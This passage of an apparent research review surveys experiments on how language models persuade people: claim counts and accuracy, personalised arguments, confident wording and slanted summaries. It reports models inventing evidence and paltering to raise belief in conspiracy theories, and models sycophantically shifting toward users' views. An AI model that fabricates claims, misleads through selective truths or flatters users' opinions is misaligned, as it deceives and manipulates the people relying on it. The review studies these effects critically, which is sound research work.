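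The coached debaters don't fit the theory well. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of about 5. The slowed-down model made more than twice as many claims but was no more persuasive. After adjusting for the number of claims, humans were an estimated 1.4 points more persuasive than models, with an interval from −0.1 to 3.0. That difference could be chance, but skilled humans may partly make up for having fewer facts in ways that counting claims doesn't measure.

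The theory also has to be about the total number of claims rather than their density. Based on the averages in the table, the slowed-down model made about 3.4 claims per 100 words, yet it persuaded less than the unrestricted model, which made about 1.9.

Even if claims do cause persuasion, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' data fit at least three explanations. Each claim may make the case slightly more convincing. A long list may be more likely to contain the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without judging each one.

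If most of the persuasion comes from a single argument that suits the participant, a model with enough information about that person could persuade them with far fewer claims. If people instead respond mainly to the number of claims, weak or false claims should persuade them about as well as good ones.

### Accuracy falls as persuasion rises

Most of the claims in the British experiments were true. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a model with web search to rate 466,769 claims for accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100, and 81% scored above 50. The model's ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

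But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o received the information instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The instruction also reduced the accuracy of GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower. The reward model lowered the accuracy of the Llama models by about 2 points.

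To estimate what someone could achieve by combining everything that worked, the researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations with the most promising mix of language model, training and instructions. These shifted opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, compared with 5.6, and 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%.

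David Rand, who worked on both the British and the election experiments, thinks that a model pressed for a very large number of facts will run out of good ones and use weaker ones, as he told Science News for *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. On this view, false claims are a by-product of making many claims and do not themselves make the model more persuasive.

There is some evidence that inaccurate claims do not in themselves make a model more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told one Llama model to use made-up information, and it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information instruction. This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points. A more informative result is that, across all their conditions, having more inaccurate claims was not associated with more persuasion once the researchers accounted for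 the total number of claims. Training by imitation also made models about 5 points more accurate without making them less persuasive, so the trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness is not inevitable.

False claims do not seem to be much less persuasive than true ones. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' study of expert persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better (R² = 0.89) than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75), as would be expected if the inaccurate claims were also persuading people.

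Participants in that study mostly failed to notice inaccurate claims. After each conversation they rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up", and these ratings barely correlated (0.05) with the share of claims that were inaccurate. The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Participants could hardly have checked dozens of claims during a 14-minute conversation, and many were probably about things they had never looked up.

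In all three countries in the election experiments, models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for the right-leaning candidate, even though they were told to stick to facts. Waldron reports that politically balanced groups of ordinary people reached the same conclusion as the AI fact-checker, so bias in the fact-checker is a less likely explanation. Czarnek suggests that models reproduce a pattern in what people share online, where earlier American research found more misleading content on the right.

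### Arguing for conspiracy theories

On most policy questions, a model can find true facts for either side. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) studied a harder case, in which the model had to argue for something probably false. Its four experiments included 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. A fact-check of the theories in the first three experiments classified 91% as false.

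The researchers then randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory. They allowed it to invent evidence in three of the experiments, and told it to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" in the other. The table shows how much belief changed, and how many of the model's claims were false when it promoted the theory.

| Model | Change when promoting | Change when debunking | False claims when promoting |
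|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

The experiments had no control group, so these are changes from before the conversation to after it. Regression to the mean cannot explain them, because both groups started near the middle of the scale and moved in opposite directions.

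When allowed to lie, GPT-4o was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them. OpenAI's normal safeguards made little difference, and the standard version tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. In the first two experiments, participants also thought the promoting model gave stronger arguments and more new information than the debunking model, and did not see it as more biased.

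Instructing the model to be truthful cut the promoting effect by about two thirds and left the debunking effect almost unchanged. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory as assigned, and often argued against it while laying out the facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was still only 64% of the standard version's.

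This comparison is less reliable than the one between promoting and debunking, because the truthful version was tested on a separately recruited group. That group's average age was 48, compared with 59 in the experiment with standard GPT-4o. However, debunking worked about equally well in both experiments, so the group that used the truthful version does not seem to have been harder to persuade in general.

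The result seems to conflict with the British finding that made-up information did not help. A likely reason for the difference is that few true facts support a false theory. A model arguing for a higher minimum wage can cite plenty of real studies, so inventing more adds little, but one arguing that the moon landing was fake will soon run out of material unless it invents evidence.

Among the newer models, a higher share of false claims did not always mean more persuasion. Claude raised belief the most when promoting the theories, with about half the share of false claims that Grok and Gemini had. The researchers also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them. Belief fell by 14 points among people assigned to the version told to promote the theories, and only 3.6% of that version's claims were false. A developer can evidently build a capable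 model that resists such instructions, but the other three companies' models did not resist them.

The damage was also easy to undo in the short term. After the first experiment, people who had talked with the promoting model had a second conversation, in which another model corrected the false claims. Their belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. Outside an experiment, few people would get a tailored correction minutes after hearing the false claims.

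Participants were also more cautious about what they would repeat in public. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. Debunking reduced the share who would post in favour of the theory by 24 points. Promoting the theory raised that share by less than 9 points with Claude and Grok, though both had shifted private beliefs by more than 20 points.

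Even in the most accurate quarter of the promoting model's conversations in each of the first three experiments, belief in the theory rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues attribute this to paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. Fact-checking each claim separately would not catch this, because the model could mention a real government cover-up from decades ago, leave out the evidence against the current theory, and let the participant draw the conclusion.

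## Personalised arguments

Personalisation means giving a persuader information about the participant so that it can choose arguments that suit them, instead of making many claims and relying on one of them to fit. Political campaigns call this microtargeting. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) links much of the public concern about microtargeting to Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that used Facebook data from 50 million voters to target ads in the 2016 US presidential election.

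Personalisation helps only if different people respond best to different arguments. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of an audience is young and half is old, and that two arguments shift their opinions by these amounts:

| Invented data, in points | Young people | Old people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument A for everyone | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Argument B for everyone | 7 | 11 | 9 |
| The better argument for each group | 12 | 11 | 11.5 |
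| The worse argument for each group | 7 | 8 | 7.5 |

A persuader with no data should use argument A on everyone. Compared with that, perfect tailoring would add 1.5 points, while mixing up the two groups would subtract 2.5. Tailoring therefore does better only if the persuader guesses a person's group correctly more than 62.5% of the time. If argument A worked best on both groups, tailoring would add nothing, even with perfect data.

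### How models tailor arguments

The simplest way to personalise an argument is to add demographic facts about the reader to the model's instructions. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Does political microtargeting with large language models offer persuasive returns?* gives the example of a 28-year-old non-religious liberal woman with a college degree, who would get a very different message than a 61-year-old religious conservative man who only finished high school would. The model has to infer what such people find convincing from general patterns in its training data.

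A language model has less to infer about a participant if researchers also give it the participant's own opinion and reasons, which they can collect in a survey before the conversation. Developers can also train a model on past conversations and facts about the people who took part, so that it learns which arguments persuaded which people.

A model can also infer things it hasn't been told. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) cites research in which models inferred people's political preferences from as little as a single tweet. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, warn that software could infer people's personalities from what they read and then write ads to match, with no human involved. During a conversation, the participant's messages provide similar clues.

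### The GPT-4 debates

The best-known evidence for personalisation comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). Between December 2023 and April 2024, 900 Americans debated online against either GPT-4 or another participant. The preregistered experiment had 12 conditions, with 50 debates in each. The conditions combined two kinds of opponent (human or GPT-4), two levels of information (with or without personal data) and three groups of topics, sorted by how strongly people tend to feel about them.

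1. Participants reported their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.
2. They rated their agreement with one of 30 propositions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, from 1 to 5.
3. A computer assigned them a side at random, regardless of what they thought. They had four minutes to make their case, three to answer their opponent and three to conclude.
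4. They rated the proposition again and guessed whether their opponent was a human or an AI.

In the personalised conditions, the opponent saw the participant's answers from the first step. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these answers "astutely" when choosing arguments likely to persuade that person.

The main result is a change in the odds of a final rating above any given point on the scale. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The researchers flipped ratings where necessary so that a higher number always meant more agreement with the opponent. The table compares each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal data.

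| Opponent | Change in odds of higher agreement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Only the first result is statistically significant. In that result, GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than humans without it, but the difference includes any advantage GPT-4 would have had without the data. Measuring the effect of the data alone requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it.

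The original article also reported that this difference was significant, but Salvi and colleagues withdrew that result in *Author Correction* (2026) because of a calculation error. Personal data raised GPT-4's odds by an estimated 48.7%, but the interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so chance could explain the difference. The correction attributes this to the small number of people in each condition. The experiment therefore suggests, but does not establish, that personal data helped GPT-4.

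The researchers limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences per stage, and the humans wrote longer texts, so the number of claims alone does not easily explain why GPT-4 won. The two versions of GPT-4 wrote in much the same style, with similar amounts of analytical and emotional language. Salvi and colleagues suspect that personal data changed which issues GPT-4 raised, but they did not test this.

Humans may have gained nothing from the data because they had limited time to read a profile and work out how to use it.

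In every condition except personalised GPT-4, participants on average moved towards the side they had been told to argue. Defending a position may have strengthened their belief in it, so much of GPT-4's advantage may have come from overcoming this tendency. The tendency would not arise when someone just asks a chatbot a question.

About three quarters of the people who debated GPT-4 correctly guessed that it was an AI. Their guesses do not seem to explain the result, because the 81% increase fell only to 70% when the researchers adjusted for what people believed about their opponent.

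### What the 64.4% means

News reports and later papers often quote a different figure from this experiment, that personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time. It comes from the same odds ratio (OR). An increase of 81.2% means that the odds are 1.812 times as high, and the conversion is:

p = OR / (1 + OR) = 1.812 / 2.812 = 0.644

When a person who debated personalised GPT-4 is compared with a similar person who debated a human, p is the probability that the first person ended up agreeing more with their opponent, excluding ties. This probability is about 64.4%, and the confidence interval, converted in the same way, runs from 56% to 72%. If GPT-4 and the human were equally persuasive, p would be 50%.

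Ties are common on a five-point scale. If, hypothetically, 40% of pairs were tied, GPT-4 would be ahead in 39% of all pairs and the human in 21%. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* is one of the papers that quote the 64.4% without mentioning that it excludes ties.

The 81% figure is an increase in odds. It does not mean that GPT-4 persuaded 81% of people, or that 81% more people changed their minds. If 30% of people ended up on their opponent's side after debating a human, odds 1.812 times as high would raise that to about 44%.

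In a simpler analysis by Salvi and colleagues, personalised GPT-4 moved people 0.36 steps further along the five-point scale than humans did. That is roughly 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100, with an interval from 3 to 15.

### Tailored and untailored messages

Larger experiments that compared tailored with untailored arguments have found small gains from tailoring or none. Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write 200-word messages on four issues for 8,587 people. Some participants read a message tailored to between one and nine facts about them. Others read a message tailored to false facts, or a generic one written without personal data. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinions compared with a control group.

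| Issue | Correctly tailored | Generic | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

The generic messages did slightly better on average than the correctly tailored ones, though the difference could be due to chance. Using more facts didn't reliably help either, and no single fact was more useful than the others. The renewable energy messages hardly changed anyone's views, probably because most people already supported the policy.

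Wrongly tailored messages were half as persuasive as generic ones, a statistically significant difference. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* found the same pattern with charity appeals. Correctly personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one of its two studies, while appeals aimed at the wrong kind of person consistently did worse. A persuader with unreliable data about people could therefore do better by sending a generic message.

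Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations for their result. The best argument may depend on the issue rather than the audience. GPT-4 may be wrong about what particular groups believe. Or its training may have led it to treat every member of a group as typical, producing stereotyped messages that put people off. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they stress that they tested one model with one set of instructions and do not conclude that personalisation cannot work.

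*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, on immigration and on teachers' political views in the classroom. All of GPT-4's approaches moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points, and neither a tailored message nor a six-turn conversation clearly beat a single generic message. The experiments could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more, so they might have missed a smaller benefit.

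The British experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues were large enough to find one. They tested three methods of personalisation in live conversations:

- They added the participant's starting rating and written reasons to the model's instructions.
- They trained models on a set of conversations, about half of which came with the participants' ratings, reasons and nine further facts, including age, party and trust in AI.
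- They gave the same information to the reward model that chose among the drafted replies.

Conversations without personalisation moved opinions by 8.5 points. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), or about 5%. No method of personalisation added more than 1 point in any experiment. The instruction to use facts and evidence added about five times as much as personalisation.

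The researchers conclude that people differ only slightly in which arguments work on them, but add that small effects can matter at scale. Tailoring costs a campaign little once it has the data, and half a point across millions of conversations could matter in a close vote.

### Why the results differ

The findings disagree partly because the studies make different comparisons. The 81% in the GPT-4 debates compares a model that has personal data with humans who do not. Hackenburg and Margetts, Argyle and colleagues, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues all compared a model with and without personalisation. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reviews earlier work in which the choice of comparison mattered. In three political experiments, every participant got personalised answers, and a later analysis ranked personalisation as the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment added a group that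 got unpersonalised answers and found personalisation ineffective.

Some of the more positive findings also rely on people's own judgments of how persuasive a message is. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites research in which people judged political ads matched to their personality to be more persuasive than generic ones. People may like an ad that seems written for them without changing their minds.

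Better data might make personalisation more effective. It is hard to tell from age and education why a person holds an opinion, and Salvi and colleagues and *Personalized to Persuade* both suggest using psychological traits such as personality or moral values. But the British models had people's own written reasons, which should be more useful than demographics. Personalisation still added less than a point, so poor data can't fully explain the small gains.

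The topic may matter too. In the GPT-4 debates, the personalised model's advantage over humans was no longer significant on the topics people felt most strongly about. However, the estimate was still an increase of 64% (interval −15% to +216%), so the experiment cannot show whether strong opinions protect people from tailored arguments. Hackenburg and Margetts' results also varied widely between issues, with tailoring appearing slightly helpful on digital privacy but counterproductive on China sanctions.

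Any live conversation is already personalised to some extent. When a participant writes that they oppose a tax because their parents are struggling, a model can respond to that just as well without personal data about them. The 0.43 points in the British experiments therefore measure only what a model gains from having such data before the conversation begins, not what it gains by responding to what people say.

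Large experiments have so far found little benefit from personalising either static messages or conversations. Data collected in advance might matter more for static messages, which cannot adapt to the reader as a conversation can. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* suggested the opposite, that personalisation might be more useful in conversations.

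### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

A model could also adapt to signals that people do not know they are giving. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people wear a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In two of them, the model received data on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn, with instructions to infer their state of mind and adapt its tone. The researchers told participants about this only after the second conversation.

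Before participants knew, they rated the model's persuasiveness at 3.8 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.3 when it did not. After they knew, the gap shrank from 1.4 points to 0.3, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

The researchers measured opinion change separately. Across all four conversations, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the model's side on a seven-point scale when the model had the signals (interval 0.06 to 1.07). People moved towards the model in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and in 12 of 46 without them. Unlike the ratings, this effect did not clearly change once people knew about the sensing. Telling people may therefore have made them think less of the model's arguments without protecting their opinions. But the conversations in which they knew always came last, so Wei and colleagues cannot separate the effect of knowing from that of time.

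The shift of 0.57 points would be almost 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, more than 20 times the gain from personalisation in the British experiments. But an estimate from 24 people is very uncertain, and the signals may not have caused the shift. When the researchers withheld the signals, they also removed the instructions to infer the participant's state and adapt to it. The model's style also changed. With the signals, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without them. A more assertive style might have persuaded people even if it wasn't adapted to their heart signals. Giving the model the same instructions but another person's signals would be a better test.

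### When the user moves the model

A model that adapts to a person may also shift towards that person's view. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) recruited 266 Americans to discuss one of 50 controversial topics and measured how far the participants' and the model's stances moved. GPT-4o began by arguing against the participant's view. For one group, its instructions included the participant's demographics, psychological traits, opinions and written reasons. A control group read an opposing statement and could search the web. The table shows the average size of the change on a five-point scale, regardless of direction.

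| | Statement only | Standard chatbot | Personalised chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's opinion | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Model's stated position | 0 | 1.19 | 1.48 |

Participants who talked with a chatbot changed their ratings slightly more than the control group, but neither difference was significant. Because the measure ignores direction, it also counts people who became more certain of their original view. The model's position changed much more, usually moving towards the participant's and close to neutral.

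Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalisation made both the participants and the chatbots move further, but their data are too weak to establish this. The two groups of participants who used a chatbot differed by only 0.06 points. The models differed by 0.29 points, but the published averages and standard deviations imply a margin of error of about 0.34. Six participants with the personalised chatbot moved so far that they swapped sides with it, compared with one with the standard chatbot, which is the clearest hint of an effect on people.

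The model's movement fits sycophancy, a known tendency of models to agree too readily with their users, partly because companies train them to give answers people like. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that personal information made models more emotionally accommodating, while its effect on whether they kept an independent view depended on the role they were playing.

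This tendency may help explain why personalisation adds so little to persuasion, because a model that knows a person's reasons can use them to argue back or to find points of agreement. Participants in Jiang and colleagues' experiment also underestimated how far the model had moved towards them. The researchers warn that people may take such a model's agreement as independent support for their views.

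## Confident wording

Models might also persuade by sounding certain. People may assume that a confident persuader knows more, a tendency psychologists call the confidence heuristic. If this explains much of the models' success, a model could be persuasive without many facts or any information about the participant.

### Measuring certainty in a text

Researchers measure conviction wording by counting three kinds of words. Hedges, such as "might", "probably" and "in my opinion", signal doubt. Intensifiers, such as "very" and "strongly", make a statement more forceful. Absolutes, such as "completely" and "totally", push it to the limit. A text shows high conviction if it has many intensifiers and absolutes and few hedges. These two invented sentences make the same claim with different certainty:

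- "Rent control might reduce the supply of housing, and the evidence probably supports this."
- "Rent control will reduce the supply of housing, and the evidence completely supports this."

A count of fact-checkable claims would not distinguish them.

Word counts are a crude measure of confidence. In the quiz study, Liu and colleagues counted eight absolutes, which did not include "definitely". Their intensifiers included "so", "right" and "well", which often have nothing to do with certainty. People can also sound sure without using any of the listed words. For example, one human persuader in the quiz insisted that Darwin's ship was the Terrier and claimed to have read all the letters between Darwin and the captain.

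### Absolutes in the quiz study

Claude beat the human persuaders in the quiz by about 8 points, and Liu and colleagues searched more than 10,000 chats for an explanation. Humans used hedges about 40% more often than the models, relative to message length. Claude used more absolutes than the humans but fewer intensifiers.

The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. For absolutes, the calculation is:

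part of the lead that passes through absolutes = a × b

Claude used an estimated 0.15 more absolutes per 100 words, and each additional absolute per 100 words went with an estimated 10.4-point rise in compliance. Absolutes therefore accounted for about 1.5 points of Claude's lead.

Liu and colleagues also analysed five features of the text together. The table shows how many points of the lead they attributed to each.

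| Feature | Claude compared with humans | Points of the lead | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolutes | More | 1.4 | Yes |
| Total length | Much longer | 4.8 | No |
| Intensifiers | Fewer | 0.3 | No |
| Hedges | Fewer | −0.2 | No |
| Emotional tone | No clear difference | −0.2 | No |
| Everything else | – | 1.7 | No |

Absolutes were the only statistically significant feature, but they accounted for less than a fifth of the lead. The estimate for length was more than three times as large but very imprecise, with an interval from −1.4 to 10.9 points. Absolutes reached significance because their estimate was more precise, so the analysis doesn't show that confidence mattered more than length.

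Mediation analysis also cannot show that absolutes persuaded anyone. The researchers randomly assigned people to Claude or a human, so they can conclude that who was writing caused the difference in wording. But they did not randomise the wording, so b is only a correlation. Agreement could lead to absolutes, if persuaders tend to write "absolutely" when a quiz taker has just agreed with them. Absolutes may also appear alongside something else that persuades people, such as a clear explanation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility. They had not planned the analysis in advance.

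The small size of the difference is another reason for doubt. An extra 0.15 absolutes per 100 words comes to about one extra word in the 700 that Claude wrote over a quiz. A single "totally" is unlikely to have changed many answers, so the extra absolutes are more plausibly a sign of a broader style. DeepSeek used absolutes even more often than Claude but was less persuasive.

### Plainer wording in the expert study

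Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues counted the same three kinds of words in their conversations about British policy and found a different pattern. The models used fewer absolutes, intensifiers and hedges than the human persuaders. Adjusting for all three did not reduce the models' lead in persuasiveness.

In the formula above, *a* would now be negative for absolutes, so absolutes could explain the lead only if using them made a persuader less convincing. The models' lack of hedges could still have helped them. The adjustment suggests it did not help much, but that result also relies on correlations, because nobody randomised the wording in this study.

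The two studies' results may differ because their tasks differed. A quiz taker who is unsure of the name of Darwin's ship has few arguments to weigh, so the persuader's certainty is one of the few clues available. The models in the policy conversations gave participants many more facts to consider.

The models and their instructions also differed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 date from 2024, while the researchers in the expert study used mostly newer models and told them to persuade by providing information. That instruction probably encourages a plain style, because a sentence with a statistic needs little emphasis. The human persuaders also differed. Debaters and canvassers may write more emphatically than the survey participants in the quiz, which would make any model look restrained by comparison. Neither study tested these explanations.

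### Changing only the wording

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested whether confidence persuades people by presenting the same facts in different tones. Their preregistered experiment had 304 American participants, who each judged 24 claims, half factual and half opinions from an online debate forum. They rated each claim from 0 to 100, read an AI answer about it and rated it again. The scale left out 50, so they always had to take a side.

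The answers varied in detail and confidence. A low-detail answer gave one source and one key fact, while a high-detail answer gave at least two of each and at least two statistics. Low-confidence answers contained hedges such as "I'm not sure", high-confidence answers contained phrases such as "undoubtedly", and neutral answers contained neither. The researchers had a model rewrite the neutral answer to produce the hedged and confident versions without changing its content.

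Wu and colleagues measured two kinds of change. A switch means that the participant crossed the midpoint of the scale. A shift is the number of points by which they moved towards the AI's side:

shift = s × (rating after − rating before)

Here s is 1 if the AI supported the claim and −1 if it opposed it. If the AI supports a claim, someone who moves from 20 to 45 has shifted by 25 points without switching, while someone who moves from 45 to 55 has switched but shifted by only 10 points.

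| Wording | Average shift | How much people said the AI influenced them (0 to 100) | Moved away from the AI's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 | 56.7 | 22.7% |
| Neutral | 15.6 | 63.1 | 17.6% |
| Confident | 13.2 | 61.9 | 17.5% |

Neutral wording produced the largest shifts. After adjusting for factors such as the type of claim and how strongly people held their first opinion, Wu and colleagues estimated that neutral answers shifted people by 5.8 points more than hedged ones, and confident answers by 3.4 points more. Extra detail added 3.7 points. These differences were larger among people who started out unsure.

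Neutral wording and extra detail each roughly doubled the odds of switching. Confident wording did not significantly increase switching compared with hedged wording. Wu and colleagues suggest that very assertive language can strengthen or weaken a view but is less likely to overturn it.

But the evidence that strong wording backfires is weak. The shifts produced by neutral and confident answers differed by about 2.4 points, which by a rough calculation is only just more than chance would produce. The confident answers also contained phrases such as "I can confidently say", which may have sounded odd in a short factual answer. More natural confident wording might work better.

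The advantage of neutral answers over hedged ones is much clearer, but it does not mean that people were irrational. A hedge is information, so a sensible listener should move less when an adviser says that the 2016 Olympics might have been in Rio than when the adviser says that they were. In the factual half of the experiment the AI was always right, so its hedges made people less accurate than they could have been. The neutral version was also close to how the model wrote by default, since Wu and colleagues noticed that its answers contained no hedges unless they asked for them.

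### Less scrutiny without more agreement

Confident wording may make people read less critically even when it does not change their opinions. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people an AI's moral judgment about an image and a short text, along with its reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, and some left out an important step, contradicted itself or included an invented detail. The researchers randomly assigned hedged, neutral or confident wording and asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error.

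With hedged wording, 50% of participants reported an error, compared with 47% with neutral wording and 41% with confident wording. Trust in the AI and agreement with its judgment hardly changed, with agreement staying between 3.7 and 3.9 on a seven-point scale.

The averages show that these percentages include people who saw sound reasoning, so some of the fall could come from fewer people reporting errors that weren't there. But the effect was strongest when the reasoning left something out, which suggests that people also missed real errors. Omissions were already the hardest errors to spot, with only 39% of people noticing them, compared with more than 65% for contradictions and inventions. Confident wording could therefore be most useful to a persuader whose statements are all true but one-sided.

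Park and colleagues also found words that signal certainty in roughly 35 to 50% of six models' explanations of their reasoning, and hedges in 24 to 48%. Some of the instructions included an explicit request to state a degree of certainty, so hedges may be rarer in ordinary answers.

### When an AI expresses doubt

If hedges make people more cautious, they should help most on wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this by adding hedges to exactly the conversation turns in which the AI was mistaken. Acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the correct turns, which had no hedges, barely changed.

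Outside an experiment, nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong, so another version placed hedges where the model's own uncertainty was high. About three in ten of these hedges were on correct turns. Acceptance of those turns dropped from 87% to 49%, while acceptance of the hedged errors dropped only from 57% to 41%. None of the differences between this version and the one without hedges was statistically significant, but they suggest that badly placed hedges could do more harm than good.

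Colour coding is another way to show doubt. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a preregistered experiment in which 4,927 American adults read search results, including AI answers from Google. Highlighting low-confidence passages made people trust the answers less. Trust also fell when the highlighting marked both high- and low-confidence passages. People may have reacted more to the reminder that an AI can be wrong than to what the colours meant.

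By contrast, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual words or parts of words made people agree with an AI more often, without making them better at finding its errors.

Readers may also overlook hedges. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people about 15 medical answers from a chatbot. Participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident, even when its wording was tentative. Their trust depended mostly on whether the advice was accurate. The researchers did not vary tone independently of accuracy, so the survey cannot isolate the effect of tone on trust.

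### Confidence compared with detail and quantity

Wu and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that confidence has an effect of its own, because they varied it separately from detail. Removing the hedges made an answer more persuasive even though its facts stayed the same. Their estimates for confidence and detail are similar, but that doesn't mean the two matter equally in a long conversation. A high-detail answer might contain only one more fact than a low-detail one, whereas the unrestricted model in the expert study made about 25 more claims per conversation than the slowed-down version.

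The model lost its lead over the debaters when it was limited in length and speed, which is indirect evidence that the lead did not come mainly from sounding sure. Those limits do not force a model to hedge, so if tone had been the main cause, much of the lead should have remained.

Certainty without reasons seems to be less persuasive than a conversation. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave some participants a one-line hint in which an AI stated, without any doubt, that one answer to a reasoning question was correct, whether or not it was. Other participants discussed the question with the AI, and these conversations were substantially more persuasive than the hints. In conversation the AI could explain, respond and flatter, so the comparison does not show which of these made the difference, although flattery was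 the strategy most closely linked to success.

Expressing doubt probably reduces persuasion by a few points, but there is little evidence that emphatic language persuades more than a plain statement. A model that states many facts without qualification is therefore likely to be more persuasive than one that makes a few claims and calls them "absolutely" certain.

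## Reading AI summaries

In most of the experiments so far, the model's task was to persuade people. But someone who asks a chatbot about a strike or a camera usually just wants information. Many people also read AI summaries they didn't ask for, because companies such as Google and Amazon display them next to search results and customer reviews. These summaries are short, plain and factual, and plainly stated facts seem to persuade people even when nobody is trying to.

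### How a true summary can lean

A summary leaves out most of its source, so whoever writes it has to choose what to keep. Those choices can favour one side even if every sentence is true. Suppose, as an invented example, that a town froze its bus drivers' pay for six years, that the drivers went on strike for five days and that 400 people missed hospital appointments. Two accurate summaries could differ in these ways:

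| Invented example | Favours the drivers | Favours the town |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Mentions the pay freeze but not the patients | Mentions the patients but not the pay freeze |
| Order | Starts with the pay freeze | Starts with the missed appointments |
| Emphasis | Three sentences on pay, one on patients | One sentence on pay, three on patients |
| Choice of words | "The drivers stood firm for five days" | "The drivers left the town without buses for five days" |

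As with paltering, checking the sentences one by one would not reveal the slant. Readers may not notice it either, since people in Park and colleagues' experiment missed omissions more often than any other type of error.

The order of the source text can also slant a model's summary. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, had six models summarise Amazon reviews and news interviews, then measured how closely each summary matched the beginning, middle and end of the original. About 10% of the summaries matched the beginning clearly better than the middle. For product reviews, the rate ranged from 5% to 24% depending on the model. If a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, a summary that favours the beginning will make the product sound better than the reviewer thought. Not all of this emphasis on the beginning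 is distortion, since people often put their main point first.

A summary can also mislead by looking balanced. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which AI summaries of social media threads led readers to mistake polarised discussions for balanced ones.

### Summaries of search results

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test of selection in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. In April 2025 they showed 2,004 American adults a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a topic listed the same 12 results in random order, of which four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral.

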